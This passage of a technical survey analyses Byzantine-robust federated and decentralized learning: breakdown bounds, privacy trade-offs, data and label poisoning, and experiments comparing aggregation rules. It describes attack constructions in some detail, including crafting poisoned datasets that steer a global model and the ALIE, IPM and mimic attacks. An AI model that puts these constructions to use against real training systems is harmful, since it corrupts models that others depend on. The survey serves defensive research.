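which never allows more than 14.6% of clients to be Byzantine, and only 0.24% when L/μ = 10. The method is useful only when a client's own loss has several minimisers, since a single one would already be the shared answer.

### Sparse networks

Often a client can reach only a few others, its neighbours. In ordinary gossip, each client repeatedly moves its vector towards those of its neighbours:

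x_i ← x_i − η × (sum of w_ij(x_i − x_j) over the neighbours j),

where w_ij is the weight of the link and η is a step size. Without attackers, a suitable step size brings everyone to the overall mean if the network is connected.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) shows that a single Byzantine client among 201 can be enough to stop honest clients from computing their mean accurately. Suppose that 100 honest clients, all linked to each other, start with 0 and have two links to the outside. One link seems to lead to another group of 100 clients who all have 0, and the other to a group of 100 who all have 1. Only one of these groups is real, and the Byzantine client has invented the other. The honest mean is 0 if the first group is real and ½ if the second is. Clients know only their own neighbours and can't tell which case they are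 in, so their output is off by at least ¼ in one of them.

The corrupted fraction is therefore a poor measure of the danger in a sparse network. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, use two other quantities. The first, b, is the largest total weight of links from any honest client to Byzantine neighbours. If all links have weight 1, b is simply a number of neighbours. The second is the algebraic connectivity λ₂ of the network formed by the honest clients. Assign a number z_i to every honest client so that the numbers sum to zero and are not all zero. Then λ₂ is the smallest possible value of

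(sum of w_ij(z_i − z_j)² over honest links) / (sum of z_i² over honest clients).

λ₂ is zero if the honest network falls into separate parts, and small if only a few links join two large parts. For two groups of 100 joined by one link, λ₂ is about 0.02. For a complete network with links of weight 1, it is n − f.

Gaucher and colleagues ask only that communication helps. Afterwards, the honest vectors' average squared distance from the original honest mean must be at most r times the original variance, for some r < 1. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee this for every network with given values of b and λ₂ unless

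2b < λ₂.

In a complete network this becomes 2f < n − f, so fewer than a third of the clients may be Byzantine.

A network of 12 clients shows where the limit comes from. The clients form three groups of four, A, B and C. Each client is linked to everyone in its own group and to one client in each of the other groups, and all links have weight 1. Suppose the clients in C are Byzantine, so b = 1. If z is 1 in A and −1 in B, each of the four links between A and B contributes 4, and the squares of the eight numbers sum to 8. The ratio is 16/8 = 2, the smallest possible, so λ₂ = 2b.

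Let A start with 0 and B with 1. The Byzantine clients behave towards A as if they had started with 0, and towards B as if they had started with 1. A cannot rule out that A and C are the honest groups, all starting with 0, so A must output 0. For the same reason B must output 1, and the two groups end as far apart as they started. Every honest client has four honest neighbours and only one Byzantine neighbour. With groups of 100, it would have 100 honest neighbours and one Byzantine one, but λ₂ would still be 2 and the attack would still work.

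More links between A and B make the condition 2b < λ₂ easier to meet. If each client in A and B has c links to the other group, then λ₂ = 2c, and the condition requires every client to have more links to the other honest group than to Byzantine clients.

The theorem doesn't imply that every network with 2b ≥ λ₂ is unsafe. A guarantee based on another property might cover such a network.

Gaucher and colleagues also propose an algorithm that works when 4b < λ₂. Each client moves its vector by a sum of clipped differences, as in one pass of the Huber-type rule, but uses only its neighbours' vectors. If all links have weight 1, the clipping length equals the length of the 2b-th longest difference. In a complete network, the algorithm works if just under a fifth of the clients are Byzantine. In the 12-client network, it needs c = 3, which gives λ₂ = 6. One round then reduces the average squared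 error to at most 75% of the initial variance.

Further rounds bring the honest clients into agreement, but their mean can drift a little in each round. For c = 3, the proven upper bound on the total squared drift is 32 times the initial variance, so the clients may agree on a worse value than the ones they started with.

The same method would work up to the limit 2b < λ₂ if clients knew who was honest when choosing the clipping length. Gaucher and colleagues leave open whether a practical rule can reach the same limit. The guarantee by He and colleagues for their own clipping method also depends on knowing who is honest. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) criticises this dependence as breaking the basic assumption of the problem.

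For training with that method, He and colleagues prove a lasting squared gradient length of order

δ_max × G²/γ²,

provided that δ_max is at most of order γ². Here δ_max is the largest share of an honest client's link weights that goes to Byzantine neighbours, when each client's weights (including one for its own vector) add up to 1. The spectral gap γ is the fraction of the distance to the mean that a round of gossip among the honest clients is sure to remove. In a complete network γ can be 1, and the error has the same order as the floor with a server. In one of their test networks, two groups joined by a single link, adding one random link raised γ from 0.0154 to 0.0286. This makes 1/γ² about 3.4 times smaller, so a few extra links may be the cheapest defence.

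### Hiding each client's data

Keeping data on clients' devices does not keep them secret, because the published models can reveal information about them. User-level differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single client. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* studies this guarantee with a trusted server. Take two situations that differ only in one honest client's entire dataset. For every Byzantine strategy and every set Q of possible published results, the probabilities P and P′ of Q in the two situations must satisfy

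P ≤ e^ε × P′ + δ.

In this part of the report, ε and δ measure privacy loss, and smaller values mean stronger protection. Servers usually protect privacy by adding random noise to what they publish.

For every algorithm with this guarantee, the paper proves that the expected squared gradient length ‖∇ℓ_H(θ̂)‖² is, in the worst case, of order at least

(f/n) × G² + (1 + f/n) × dG² log(1/δ)/(ε²(n − f)²).

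The expected squared distance to the honest minimiser has the same bound divided by μ². The theorem assumes f < n/2, G > 0, ε < 1 and a δ that is small but not extremely small. The hard examples are smooth and strongly convex, with μ of the same order as L.

The bound has one term for corruption, one for privacy and one for their interaction. The table gives their values for d = 10,000, ε = 0.5, δ = 0.00001 and G = 1, ignoring constant factors.

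| Source of error | Term | n = 1,000, f = 100 | n = 10,000, f = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | (f/n)G² | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Privacy | dG² log(1/δ)/(ε²(n − f)²) | 0.57 | 0.0057 |
| Interaction | f/n times the privacy term | 0.057 | 0.00057 |

As the number of clients grows, each client's data is easier to conceal among the others', so the privacy guarantee adds less error. The error caused by corrupted clients depends only on the fraction that are corrupted, so adding more clients doesn't reduce it if that fraction stays the same.

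The interaction term is less than half the privacy term because f/n is below ½. The bound ignores constant factors, so removing the interaction term would not change its order. The theorem therefore does not show that requiring both robustness and privacy adds substantially more error than the sum of what each adds separately.

When f = 0, only the privacy term remains. It has n² in the denominator and agrees with a known bound for private training on a single machine. The theorem requires ε < 1, so it doesn't cover training without privacy, which corresponds to letting ε grow. A separate lemma covers that case with the usual two-scenario argument and gives a floor of order f/(n − f) × G², the same order as for ordinary training with a server.

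The bound does not contain B, so it does not show the breakdown point 1/(2 + B²). The earlier construction with constant losses is a counterexample to the paper's claim that Byzantine clients are easy to exclude when G = 0.

### An algorithm that nearly matches the private bound

The paper's algorithm, ByzULDP, adds two steps to robust gradient descent that uses momentum and a trimmed mean. Clients first clip their gradients to a length of at most C. Before aggregating, the server replaces each client's vector m_i with βR + (1 − β)m_i, where R is the noisy aggregate it published in the previous round. One client's data can then move the trimmed mean by at most 2(1 − β)C/(n − 2f), so a β close to 1 lets the server add much less noise. Without the replacement step, the paper's error bound for non-convex losses grows without limit as training continues.

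For strongly convex losses, the lasting squared distance to the honest minimiser is at most of order

κG²/μ² + (L/μ) × (1 + f/n) × dC² log(1/δ)/(μ²ε²n²).

The trimmed mean's κ is of order f/n when f/n stays a fixed margin below one half, so the first term matches the corruption term of the lower bound. The second term matches the privacy and interaction terms if L/μ is bounded and C is of the same order as G. C can be much larger than G if honest gradients have large norms but are similar to each other. For C = 10G, the privacy part of the guarantee is a hundred times larger than the lower bound, even with L = μ.

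The proof also requires B² ≤ 1/(600κ). If a tenth of the clients are Byzantine, the trimmed mean's proven κ is about 0.84, so B² can be at most 0.002. The honest clients' losses must then have almost the same curvature.

A more serious problem is that the theorem assumes both that the loss is strongly convex and that every gradient has length at most C at every model. As stated, these assumptions contradict each other, because the gradient of a strongly convex loss grows without limit away from its minimum. Restricting training to a bounded region would remove the contradiction, but the algorithm has no step that does this, so the claim of a matching algorithm needs a small repair.

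For non-convex losses, the privacy term in ByzULDP's squared gradient bound is proportional to √d/(εn), while the matching term in the lower bound is proportional to d/(ε²n²). Ten times as many clients would reduce the first by a factor of 10 and the second by 100. It is not known which bound is closer to the true limit.

All of this relies on a server that sees every client's vector and keeps it secret. An earlier method by Allouah and colleagues avoids this by having the clients add the noise themselves. According to the comparison in the ByzULDP paper, the earlier method's error bound contains an interaction term f times as large as the privacy term, instead of f/n times. With 100 Byzantine clients among 1,000, that is a factor of 100 instead of a tenth. The lower bound doesn't show whether the interaction term has to be that much larger when training privately without a trusted server.

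## Attackers who can only change their training data

A data-poisoning attacker is weaker than a Byzantine client. It runs the prescribed software correctly but on false data, like a hospital with falsified records, so it can send only gradients of the loss on some dataset.

Restricting attackers to changing their training data doesn't remove the error floor. In the two-scenario proofs, the Byzantine clients act exactly like honest clients with other data, so each floor still holds whenever an attacker can choose data that produce the required loss. In least squares, an attacker can do this with a single data point, since (√α, √α × z) gives the loss ½α(θ − z)² and any point whose input is 0 gives a constant loss. With ten clients, two of them Byzantine, the breakdown construction needs attackers with α = 4, which the data point (2, 2z) provides. The construction also needs z to be arbitrarily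 large, so a known limit on the size of inputs and labels can prevent the breakdown, but it can't remove the floor.

In *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) prove that if f of n clients may hold poisoned data, training with noisy gradients leaves an excess loss of order at least (f/n) × G²/μ in the worst case. Their proof uses essentially the same example as Karimireddy and colleagues' proof, except that copies of a single data point produce each client's loss. Robust gradient descent with momentum and a trimmed mean reaches the same order against fully Byzantine clients, so protecting against arbitrary messages does not increase the order of the lasting error. The number of rounds also matches their lower bound for poisoning if L/μ is bounded.

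They also let the attacker corrupt b of the m data points at every client, which adds an error of order (b/m) × σ²/μ, where σ² bounds the variance of single-point gradients within a client. Corrupting a tenth of the clients adds an error of about 0.1G²/μ, while corrupting a tenth of every client's points adds about 0.1σ²/μ. They conclude that poisoning whole clients does more harm than poisoning the same fraction of points at every client when data differ between clients, but their formula supports this only if G is larger than σ.

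### Turning false gradients into false data

A Byzantine client can adapt its messages in every round, while a poisoner normally commits to a dataset before training. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which both attackers can steer the model to the same parameters.

Their setting is personalised federated learning, in which each user n keeps a local model θ_n and the server keeps a global model ρ. Each user's objective is the loss of θ_n on that user's data plus a penalty λ‖ρ − θ_n‖², and training minimises the sum of these objectives over all users. The penalty pulls the local and global models together, and as λ grows, the setting approaches ordinary federated learning. In each round, the server sends ρ to the users, and each user updates θ_n and reports 2λ(ρ − θ_n), the gradient of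 its penalty with respect to ρ.

The theorem assumes convex losses, a constant step size and local PAC\* learning. Under local PAC\* learning, a user who supplies enough data labelled by some model will get a local model arbitrarily close to that model, whatever the other users do. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that this property holds for linear and logistic regression when a user's loss is a sum over its data points, so that users with more data have more influence. Under these assumptions, a gradient attack whose messages converge can bring ρ to a chosen target if and only if some false dataset can bring ρ arbitrarily close to that target.

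For example, suppose three honest users have so much data that their local models stay at 1, 2 and 3, and an attacker wants ρ to be 10.

1. At ρ = 10, the honest users report gradients that add up to 2λ(9 + 8 + 7) = 48λ. To hold the global model there, a gradient attack must converge to −48λ.
2. A user with the local model 34 would report 2λ(10 − 34) = −48λ. The attacker can therefore get the same result by reporting honestly from a local model of 34.
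3. The attacker invents many inputs and labels them with the model 34. By local PAC\* learning, its local model ends up near 34 and the global model near 10.

In linear regression, an attacker can succeed with a single false data point. Its input has to grow in proportion to the number of users N, and its label in proportion to N², so a simple outlier check might catch it. The attacker can avoid this by using on the order of N² points with inputs of ordinary size.

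The example succeeds because the squared penalty makes ρ the mean of the local models. With the unsquared penalty λ‖ρ − θ_n‖, no user's gradient can be longer than λ, so both kinds of attack have less influence, though the equivalence still holds. Farhadkhani and colleagues tested one attacker against ten honest users with 6,000 handwritten digits each. The attacker wanted the model to label every digit as the next one, with 9 becoming 0. Its gradient attack succeeded against the squared penalty but failed against the unsquared one. Training on 2,000 synthetic images achieved the same relabelling under the squared penalty. Some of these images had pixel values outside the valid range, and an attack using only valid images needed far more images.

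Because of the equivalence, impossibility results also apply to poisoning. No algorithm can give a guarantee if half or more of the users may be poisoners. If fewer than half may be, no algorithm can guarantee a distance from the mean of the honest users' models smaller than f/(n − f) times the largest distance between two of those models. Averaging agreement in synchronous networks has the same limit.

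The theorem doesn't cover whole neural networks because many parameter settings compute the same function, so "the model behind the data" is not well defined. It can apply to the last layer if the other layers are fixed. For full networks, *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) provides experimental evidence from an attack that searches for data points whose gradients imitate a malicious gradient. As little as 1% of such points could reduce an image classifier to random guessing, although sending the malicious gradients directly was more effective overall. The attacker could create new points in every round, which someone who must commit to a dataset can't do.

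### What false labels can do

Some attackers can change labels but not inputs. For example, email users can mark spam as legitimate but cannot rewrite the messages. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the plain mean can be a good defence against such attackers.

The analysis covers softmax regression, a classifier that gives each class k a probability p_k. For a data point with input vector a, the gradient has one block per class, equal to (p_k − 1)a for the labelled class and p_k a for every other class. A false label changes which block contains the −1, but the gradient's length is still at most 2‖a‖.

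Let A be the largest distance, over all models, between a poisoned client's gradient and the honest mean gradient. Peng and colleagues prove that for non-negative inputs, such as pixel values, A is at most 2√K times the largest norm of any client's average input, where K is the number of classes. The bound holds no matter how many labels the attacker changes.

The mean of all n vectors differs from the honest mean by f/n times the distance between the average poisoned vector and the honest mean, so its error is at most (f/n)A. In the earlier example with four honest clients, an attacker moved the mean from 2.5 to −10 by sending −60. If the attacker's vector must stay within 3 of the honest mean, it can move the mean by at most 0.6.

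Putting this error into the earlier proof for robust gradient descent shows that the part of the squared gradient length that more training can't remove is at most (f/n)²A². Peng and colleagues prove a bound of the same order for noisy gradients with momentum. Their bound holds for every corrupted fraction below 1, so the error stays bounded even when most clients are poisoned.

This is consistent with the mean failing against arbitrary messages, because A is infinite when clients can send anything. A single client that departs from the protocol voids the guarantee. For softmax regression, however, the server can enforce a limit itself. If no input is longer than r, honest gradients are at most 2r long, so the server can shorten every longer vector to 2r before averaging. Each Byzantine vector is then within 4r of the honest mean, and the plain mean is off by at most 4rf/n. This bound comes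 from the short derivation given here, not from a published theorem.

The mean's bound is also consistent with the floor of order (f/n)G². The proof of that floor needs attackers who can imitate clients about G√(n/f) away from the rest. If A is that large, (f/n)²A² equals (f/n)G². If A is smaller, the attackers can't imitate such extreme clients, and the floor doesn't apply.

### When the plain mean is the better choice

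Peng and colleagues measure heterogeneity by ξ, the largest distance between any honest client's gradient and the honest mean. It is at least as large as the smallest valid G, which measures a typical distance. For every algorithm that doesn't know which clients are poisoned, they prove that the squared gradient length is, in the worst case, of order at least

(f/n)² × min{A², ξ²}.

The proof again compares two scenarios. Each client's data carry only one of two labels, and the f clients with the rarer label are honest in one scenario and poisoned in the other. At every model, the honest gradients in the two scenarios differ by (f/n) × min{A, ξ}, so at least one of them has a norm of at least half that amount.

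The plain mean has the optimal order whenever A is at most a constant times ξ. Peng and colleagues show that this happens when each honest client holds a single class that no other honest client has, provided that honest and poisoned clients have inputs of similar size. If honest clients hold similar data, ξ is small but A may be large. In that case a robust rule can detect the poisoned gradients, and the mean is the worse choice.

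They define a robust rule by the largest ratio ρ of its error to the largest honest deviation, and show that ρ is at least f/(n − 2f) or 1, whichever is smaller. The resulting guarantee for training is of order ρ²ξ². Suppose that A = ξ and there are ten clients. Ignoring a common constant, the mean's guarantee is 0.01ξ² with one poisoned client and 0.16ξ² with four. No robust rule can have a guarantee of this type below 0.016ξ² and ξ² respectively. (The trimmed mean's proven ρ² also contains a factor equal to the number of parameters or of honest clients, whichever is smaller, which their comparison table leaves out.)

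This comparison is between guarantees, and the guarantees for robust rules do not use the limit on false labels. A robust rule may therefore do better in practice than its guarantee.

Peng and colleagues tested this by training small neural networks on handwritten digits with nine honest clients and one poisoned client, which relabelled each digit y as 9 − y with some probability. Smaller values of the parameter β split the ten digits less evenly among the clients. The table shows test accuracy in percent. FABA repeatedly discards the vector furthest from the mean, and LFighter groups the vectors and discards the group that looks poisoned.

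| β | Labels flipped | Mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | All | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| 0.1 | All | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| 0.03 | All | 83.1 | 81.5 | 74.4 | 94.0 | 75.1 |
| 0.01 | All | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |
| 0.01 | None | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |

With the most uneven split, the mean was the best rule whether or not the attacker flipped labels. In the last row, no client flipped labels, yet the trimmed mean still scored more than 14 points below the plain mean, so much of its loss came from differences between honest clients' data. However, LFighter beat the mean by 11 points at β = 0.03 with all labels flipped, so the mean did not always win under high heterogeneity.

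Test accuracy also differs somewhat from the quantity the theorem bounds. When the split is very uneven, the client designated as poisoned may hold most examples of some digit. A rule that discards this client also discards those examples, which lowers accuracy on a test set with all ten digits but need not raise the honest loss. This could explain part of the mean's lead when few or no labels are false.

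### Performance on new data

The two kinds of attacker can differ in how they affect a trained model's performance on data that no client used in training. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) studies this through uniform stability, which concerns how much the expected loss on any possible data point can change if one data point of one honest client is replaced and the model is trained again. The largest such change, called the instability here, is an upper limit on the expected gap between the loss on new data and the loss on the training data.

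The results assume convex, smooth losses whose gradients have length at most M. Each client has m data points, and training runs for T rounds with step size γ. The server uses an aggregation rule called SMEA, which averages the group of n − f vectors whose largest variance in any direction is smallest. The table gives the instability divided by γM²T, ignoring constant factors. The numerical columns also omit the term with m, which is small when clients have many data points.

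| Attacker | Instability | n = 100, f = 40 | n = 100, f = 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | f/(n − f) + 1/((n − f)m) | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Byzantine, for n/3 ≤ f < n/2 | At least √(f/(n − 2f)) + 1/((n − f)m) | 1.4 | 4.9 |

When fewer than a third of the clients are Byzantine, Boudou and colleagues give only an upper bound of order √(f/(n − f)). With one attacker among 100 clients, that expression is about 0.1, compared with 0.01 for poisoning. It is still unknown whether the true difference between the two kinds of attack in this range is that large or only a constant factor.

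Even a poisoned client can make the outcome depend on one honest data point. Suppose three clients send the gradients 0, −1 and 0.995. SMEA averages the closest pair, 0 and 0.995, so the model moves down. If the first client has 100 data points and one of them changes from 0 to −1, that client's gradient becomes −0.01. The closest pair is now −0.01 and −1, so the model moves up.

Byzantine clients can do more than poisoners because they can watch the honest messages and react to them. In the hard example, half of the honest clients push the model up and half push it down, and the Byzantine clients send a value that makes SMEA discard one half. As soon as one honest data point changes, they send a different value, and the model moves the other way. A poisoner can't do this because it commits to its data in advance. Its gradients also come from a fixed smooth loss, so if two training runs reach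 nearly the same model, it sends nearly the same vectors in both.

Boudou and colleagues also construct a problem in which the gap between new and training data is exactly the instability divided by 4(n − f). On this problem, Byzantine clients can cause a larger gap than any poisoner can, by a factor of order (n − f)/√(f(n − 2f)). This expression equals 2 when a third of the clients are corrupt and 5.2 when 49 of 100 are. The gap may still be small, since with 60 honest clients it is only 1/240 of the instability. The lower bound applies only to SMEA, so the difference might be smaller under another rule.

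These results are compatible with the matching floors for the two attackers. The floors depend on how badly an attacker can mislead the server about the direction of descent, and false data can mislead it as badly as false messages can, up to a constant factor. The settings also differ, since the 2024 analysis by Farhadkhani and colleagues gives clients fresh data in every round, while Boudou and colleagues study clients who reuse a fixed dataset. The 2022 equivalence theorem covers a server that adds up the reported gradients, not one that uses a rule like SMEA.

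Boudou and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a client prove, without revealing its data, that its updates come from a dataset it committed to in advance. A Byzantine client could then only poison its training data, which would rule out the reactive attack. The floor of order (f/n) × G²/μ would remain, because the proofs can't show that the data are true.

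## What experiments show about the limits

The lower bounds prove that hard problems exist, but not that they arise in ordinary training. When Allouah and colleagues proved that the breakdown point is 1/(2 + B²), they also looked for signs of the limits in practice, using small models and making the clients' data differ as much as possible.

### Failure above one quarter

Their main test trains a logistic regression on a tenth of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each of ten honest clients holds images of a single digit. One to nine Byzantine clients join them and use a sign-flipping attack, sending gradients with reversed signs. In each of 500 rounds, the server applies nearest-neighbour mixing and then the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median.

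All four combinations fail to converge once more than a quarter of the clients are Byzantine. The design can't locate the threshold more precisely, because three attackers make up 23.1% of the clients and four make up 28.6%. (In their appendix, Allouah and colleagues write that failure occurs even before one quarter, which would mean that three attackers were enough.)

The breakdown point for B² = 2 is one quarter, but the paper goes too far in presenting its theorem as the first formal justification for the failure. Pixel values have a fixed range, which bounds the gradient variance in logistic regression, and regularisation leaves that variance unchanged. These clients therefore satisfy the (G,B) condition with B = 0 and a finite, though perhaps very large, G. For B = 0, the theorem rules out guarantees only when at least half the clients are Byzantine. The experiment found large errors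 for four methods, which does not establish that no algorithm can give a guarantee.

The four methods also share the mixing step, so they are not independent tests. A simplified calculation shows how one attack could defeat them all. Suppose the honest mean gradient, g, lies along one coordinate axis. Each of the ten honest clients sends g plus a deviation perpendicular to it, and their vectors are equally far from one another, with variance V. Every attacker sends −g.

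1. The squared distance between two honest vectors is 20V/9. From an honest vector to −g it is V + 4‖g‖². If V is more than about 3.3‖g‖², every honest vector is therefore closer to −g than to any other honest vector.
2. Mixing replaces each vector with the average of its ten nearest. Each average then contains all f copies of −g and only 10 − f honest vectors.
3. Along the direction of g, every average equals (10 − f)/10 − f/10 = 1 − f/5 times g.

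With three attackers, 40% of the honest gradient survives; with four, 20% does, and with five, none. None of the four rules can restore the rest, because all the vectors they receive agree on this component. The undefended mean would keep 43% of g with four attackers and would still point in the right direction with nine. The mean would be useless against other attacks, but the example shows why the failure of several rules under one attack is little evidence that every possible algorithm would fail.

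Even if the theorem's limit caused the threshold of one quarter, that threshold would correspond to B² = 2 only if the rules had the smallest possible robustness coefficient κ. If κ is c times that minimum, the threshold implies only that cB² = 2. With four attackers among 14 clients, the proven κ for the trimmed mean with mixing is about 24.5, so its guarantee no longer holds once B² reaches about 0.04.

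In another experiment in the same paper, training with mixing and a trimmed mean converged under four different attacks even though three of the ten clients were Byzantine, so one quarter is not a general threshold. The task was least-squares regression on mg, a small public dataset, with one data point per honest client.

### Estimating G and B

G and B must hold at every possible model, so it is hard to find tight values for them. Allouah and colleagues estimate them for the MNIST task as follows:

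1. They train without attackers to find the best model θ\*, and choose a distant model θ₀ in which every parameter is 10,000.
2. They compute the honest gradient variance V(θ) and the squared gradient length ‖∇ℓ_H(θ)‖² at 101 evenly spaced models on the line from θ₀ to θ\*.
3. For the bound that uses G alone, they set Ĝ² to the largest variance on the line.
4. For the (G,B) bound, they try 100 values of B² from 0 to (n − 2f)/f. For each one, G² is the largest value of V(θ) − B²‖∇ℓ_H(θ)‖² on the line. They keep the pair that makes fG²/(n − (2 + B²)f) smallest.

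They then compare this smallest value with fĜ²/(n − 2f), the bound from Ĝ alone. They call that bound "extremely large" by comparison and conclude that it is vacuous in practice.

The earlier clients with losses ½θ² and (3/2)(θ − 4)² show how large the gap can be. With one Byzantine client added and the line sampled from θ\* = 3 to θ₀ = 10,000, the variance reaches about 100 million, and so does the bound that uses Ĝ alone. The search over pairs finds G² = 9 and B² ≈ ¼, which give a bound of about 12, roughly eight million times smaller. The ratio is this large mostly because θ₀ was chosen so far from θ\*. Moving θ₀ ten times further away would make the ratio about a hundred times larger.

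However, 12 is too low. In the earlier attack on these clients, the model settled at θ = 0, where the squared honest gradient is 36. The sampled line lies on the other side of θ\*, so it doesn't include that model. The smallest bound that holds at every model is 36, from G² = 18 and B² = ½. Sampling one line can therefore show that a bound is loose but can't provide a guarantee.

These estimates also can't explain the failure at one quarter. The search covers only values of B² for which f/n is at most 1/(2 + B²), so it assumes the corrupted fraction is within the theorem's limit. With four attackers and ten honest clients, B² can be at most 1.5, so the search could never return 2.

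### Predicted and measured error

Allouah and colleagues also compared the guarantee for convex losses, 3κV(θ\*)/μ, with the actual excess loss after 40,000 rounds under each of the four attacks. They again used least squares on the mg data, for which they could calculate μ, L and θ\* exactly, but with 20 honest clients holding one data point each and between one and 19 attackers.

In the reported experiments, the guarantee predicts performance reliably, especially when few clients are Byzantine, and the predicted and measured error curves have similar shapes on a logarithmic scale. When more than a quarter of clients are Byzantine, the predicted error exceeds the loss at the start of training, so the guarantee gives no information. This is attributed to loose constants in the proof.

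The guarantee assumes that κ(3L_max/μ − 1) ≤ 1. Since L_max is at least μ, κ can be at most ½. But every rule has a κ of at least f/(n − 2f), which exceeds ½ when more than a quarter of the clients are Byzantine, so the guarantee doesn't apply to any rule in that range. The one-quarter threshold comes from the constant 3 in the assumption and is unrelated to the failure on MNIST.

The prediction also relied on a value of κ measured in the same runs. Allouah and colleagues took the largest ratio of the rule's squared error to the honest variance over all rounds and attacks, but a stronger attack could produce a larger ratio. For five attackers among 25 clients, the proven κ for their rule is about 7.3, and no rule can have a κ below 1/3. The close match therefore supports the form of the bound more than its use as a forecast.

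### Copying an honest client

In the mimic attack of Karimireddy and colleagues, the attackers choose an honest client to copy. They spend roughly the first pass through the data estimating the direction in which the honest clients' vectors vary most, and in each later round they copy the client whose vector lies furthest along that direction.

The accuracies given earlier for Krum and the mean come from a test by Karimireddy and colleagues, who trained a small convolutional network on MNIST for 600 rounds with 25 clients, five of them attackers. For the heterogeneous version, they sorted the images by digit before dividing them among the honest clients. They also ran a test without attackers, in which each digit had about half as many images as the one before it. The table gives test accuracy in percent. Bucketing here means averaging random pairs of vectors before applying the rule.

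| Rule | Mimic, identical data | Mimic, different data | The same with bucketing | No attack, different and imbalanced data | The same with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 93.20 | 92.73 | 92.67 | 98.75 | 98.74 |
| Krum | 90.36 | 37.33 | 53.15 | 89.90 | 93.27 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.80 | 64.27 | 78.60 | 80.36 | 95.59 |
| Geometric median | 92.92 | 78.93 | 91.17 | 82.60 | 97.34 |
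| Centred clipping | 93.16 | 91.53 | 92.56 | 98.78 | 98.75 |

Krum performs worst because the copied client's vector now has five neighbours at distance zero. If Krum selects that vector, the model learns from only one client's digits in that round. In the mean, the attack raises the vector's weight from 1/20 to 6/25, which moves the result by only a fifth of that client's deviation from the honest mean. Under this attack, the undefended mean therefore looks like the best choice.

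In the experiments without attackers, accuracy overstates how well the models learned because the test set has the same imbalance as the training data. The two most common digits make up about 75% of the test set, and the three most common about 87%. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that models with less than 90% accuracy had learned only two or three digits.

Some loss of this kind is unavoidable for a rule that protects against attackers. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* cites a 2025 result by Yang and colleagues that, even when all n clients are honest, an (f,κ)-robust rule can have a squared error of f/(n − f) times the variance. The earlier example with n − f zeros and f ones proves this, since the rule must output 0 even when everyone is honest. In that example, with 25 clients and protection against five attackers, the squared error is a quarter of the variance.

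These benchmarks are small and old, and accuracy varies between runs. When clients held different data, the standard deviation under the mimic attack over three random seeds was 6.78 points for Krum and 9.27 for the geometric median. The ranking of the rules may not hold for larger models.

Karimireddy and colleagues also estimated B² for wider versions of their network, assuming G = 0, and found that it fell as the network grew. This supports their argument about over-parameterised models, but digit recognition is a favourable case because a given image has the same correct label for every client.

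### Attacks adjusted to heterogeneous data

An experiment can show that an attack works but can't rule out a better one. Two common attacks, "a little is enough" (ALIE) and inner-product manipulation (IPM), come from research on clients with identical data. Under ALIE, attackers estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest values in each coordinate and send the mean minus z standard deviations. Under IPM, they send a small negative multiple of the honest mean.

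Karimireddy and colleagues placed five attackers among 25 clients and set z, the attackers' distance from the honest mean in standard deviations, to about 0.25, so that the attackers and the honest clients beyond them would form a majority. If the honest values follow a bell curve, about eight of the 20 honest clients lie further from the mean than the attackers, on the same side. With the five attackers, they make up 13 of the 25 clients, so the median moves to the attackers' value or beyond. If honest clients are three times as spread out, the same z moves the median three times as far. When each client holds only one digit, the honest values in a coordinate need not follow a bell curve, so a z chosen this way may be far from the most harmful one.

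Two NeurIPS 2025 workshop abstracts share the title *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity*. One reports that ALIE and IPM become much more effective when calibrated to the variance among heterogeneous clients, and often do more damage than Min-Max and Min-Sum, which were designed for such data. The other describes tests on standard datasets divided among clients in several ways, and finds that attackers have more leeway when clients' data differ. Both call for reassessing existing defences. Allouah and colleagues had already used optimised versions of ALIE and IPM to test nearest-neighbour mixing in 2023, so not all earlier results rest on untuned attacks. But a rule that withstood a given fraction of corrupted clients under an untuned attack may fail at that fraction under a stronger one.

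### Newer tests and larger models

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* contains the most direct test of the condition κB² < 1. The test uses a one-parameter model, losses that meet the (G,B) condition exactly, and an artificial aggregation rule whose squared error is always κ times the variance. For κ = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, the condition requires B² to be below 20, 10 and 5, respectively. The final error rose with B², and a larger κ narrowed the range of B² in which training worked. Since the losses and the rule are built to fit the theory, the test checks the mathematics but doesn't show how large B² is for real data.

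The same paper separates the effect of differing data from the effect of noisy gradients. In tests with 17 clients and no attackers, robust rules did noticeably worse than the plain mean when batches were large and the clients' data were very different, and momentum made almost no difference. When the data were similar and each batch held one image, momentum nearly closed the gap. When four of the 17 clients were Byzantine, a gap remained under all three attacks tested, both on MNIST and on the CIFAR-10 photographs with ResNet-20, a small image classifier. Both results agree with the theory.

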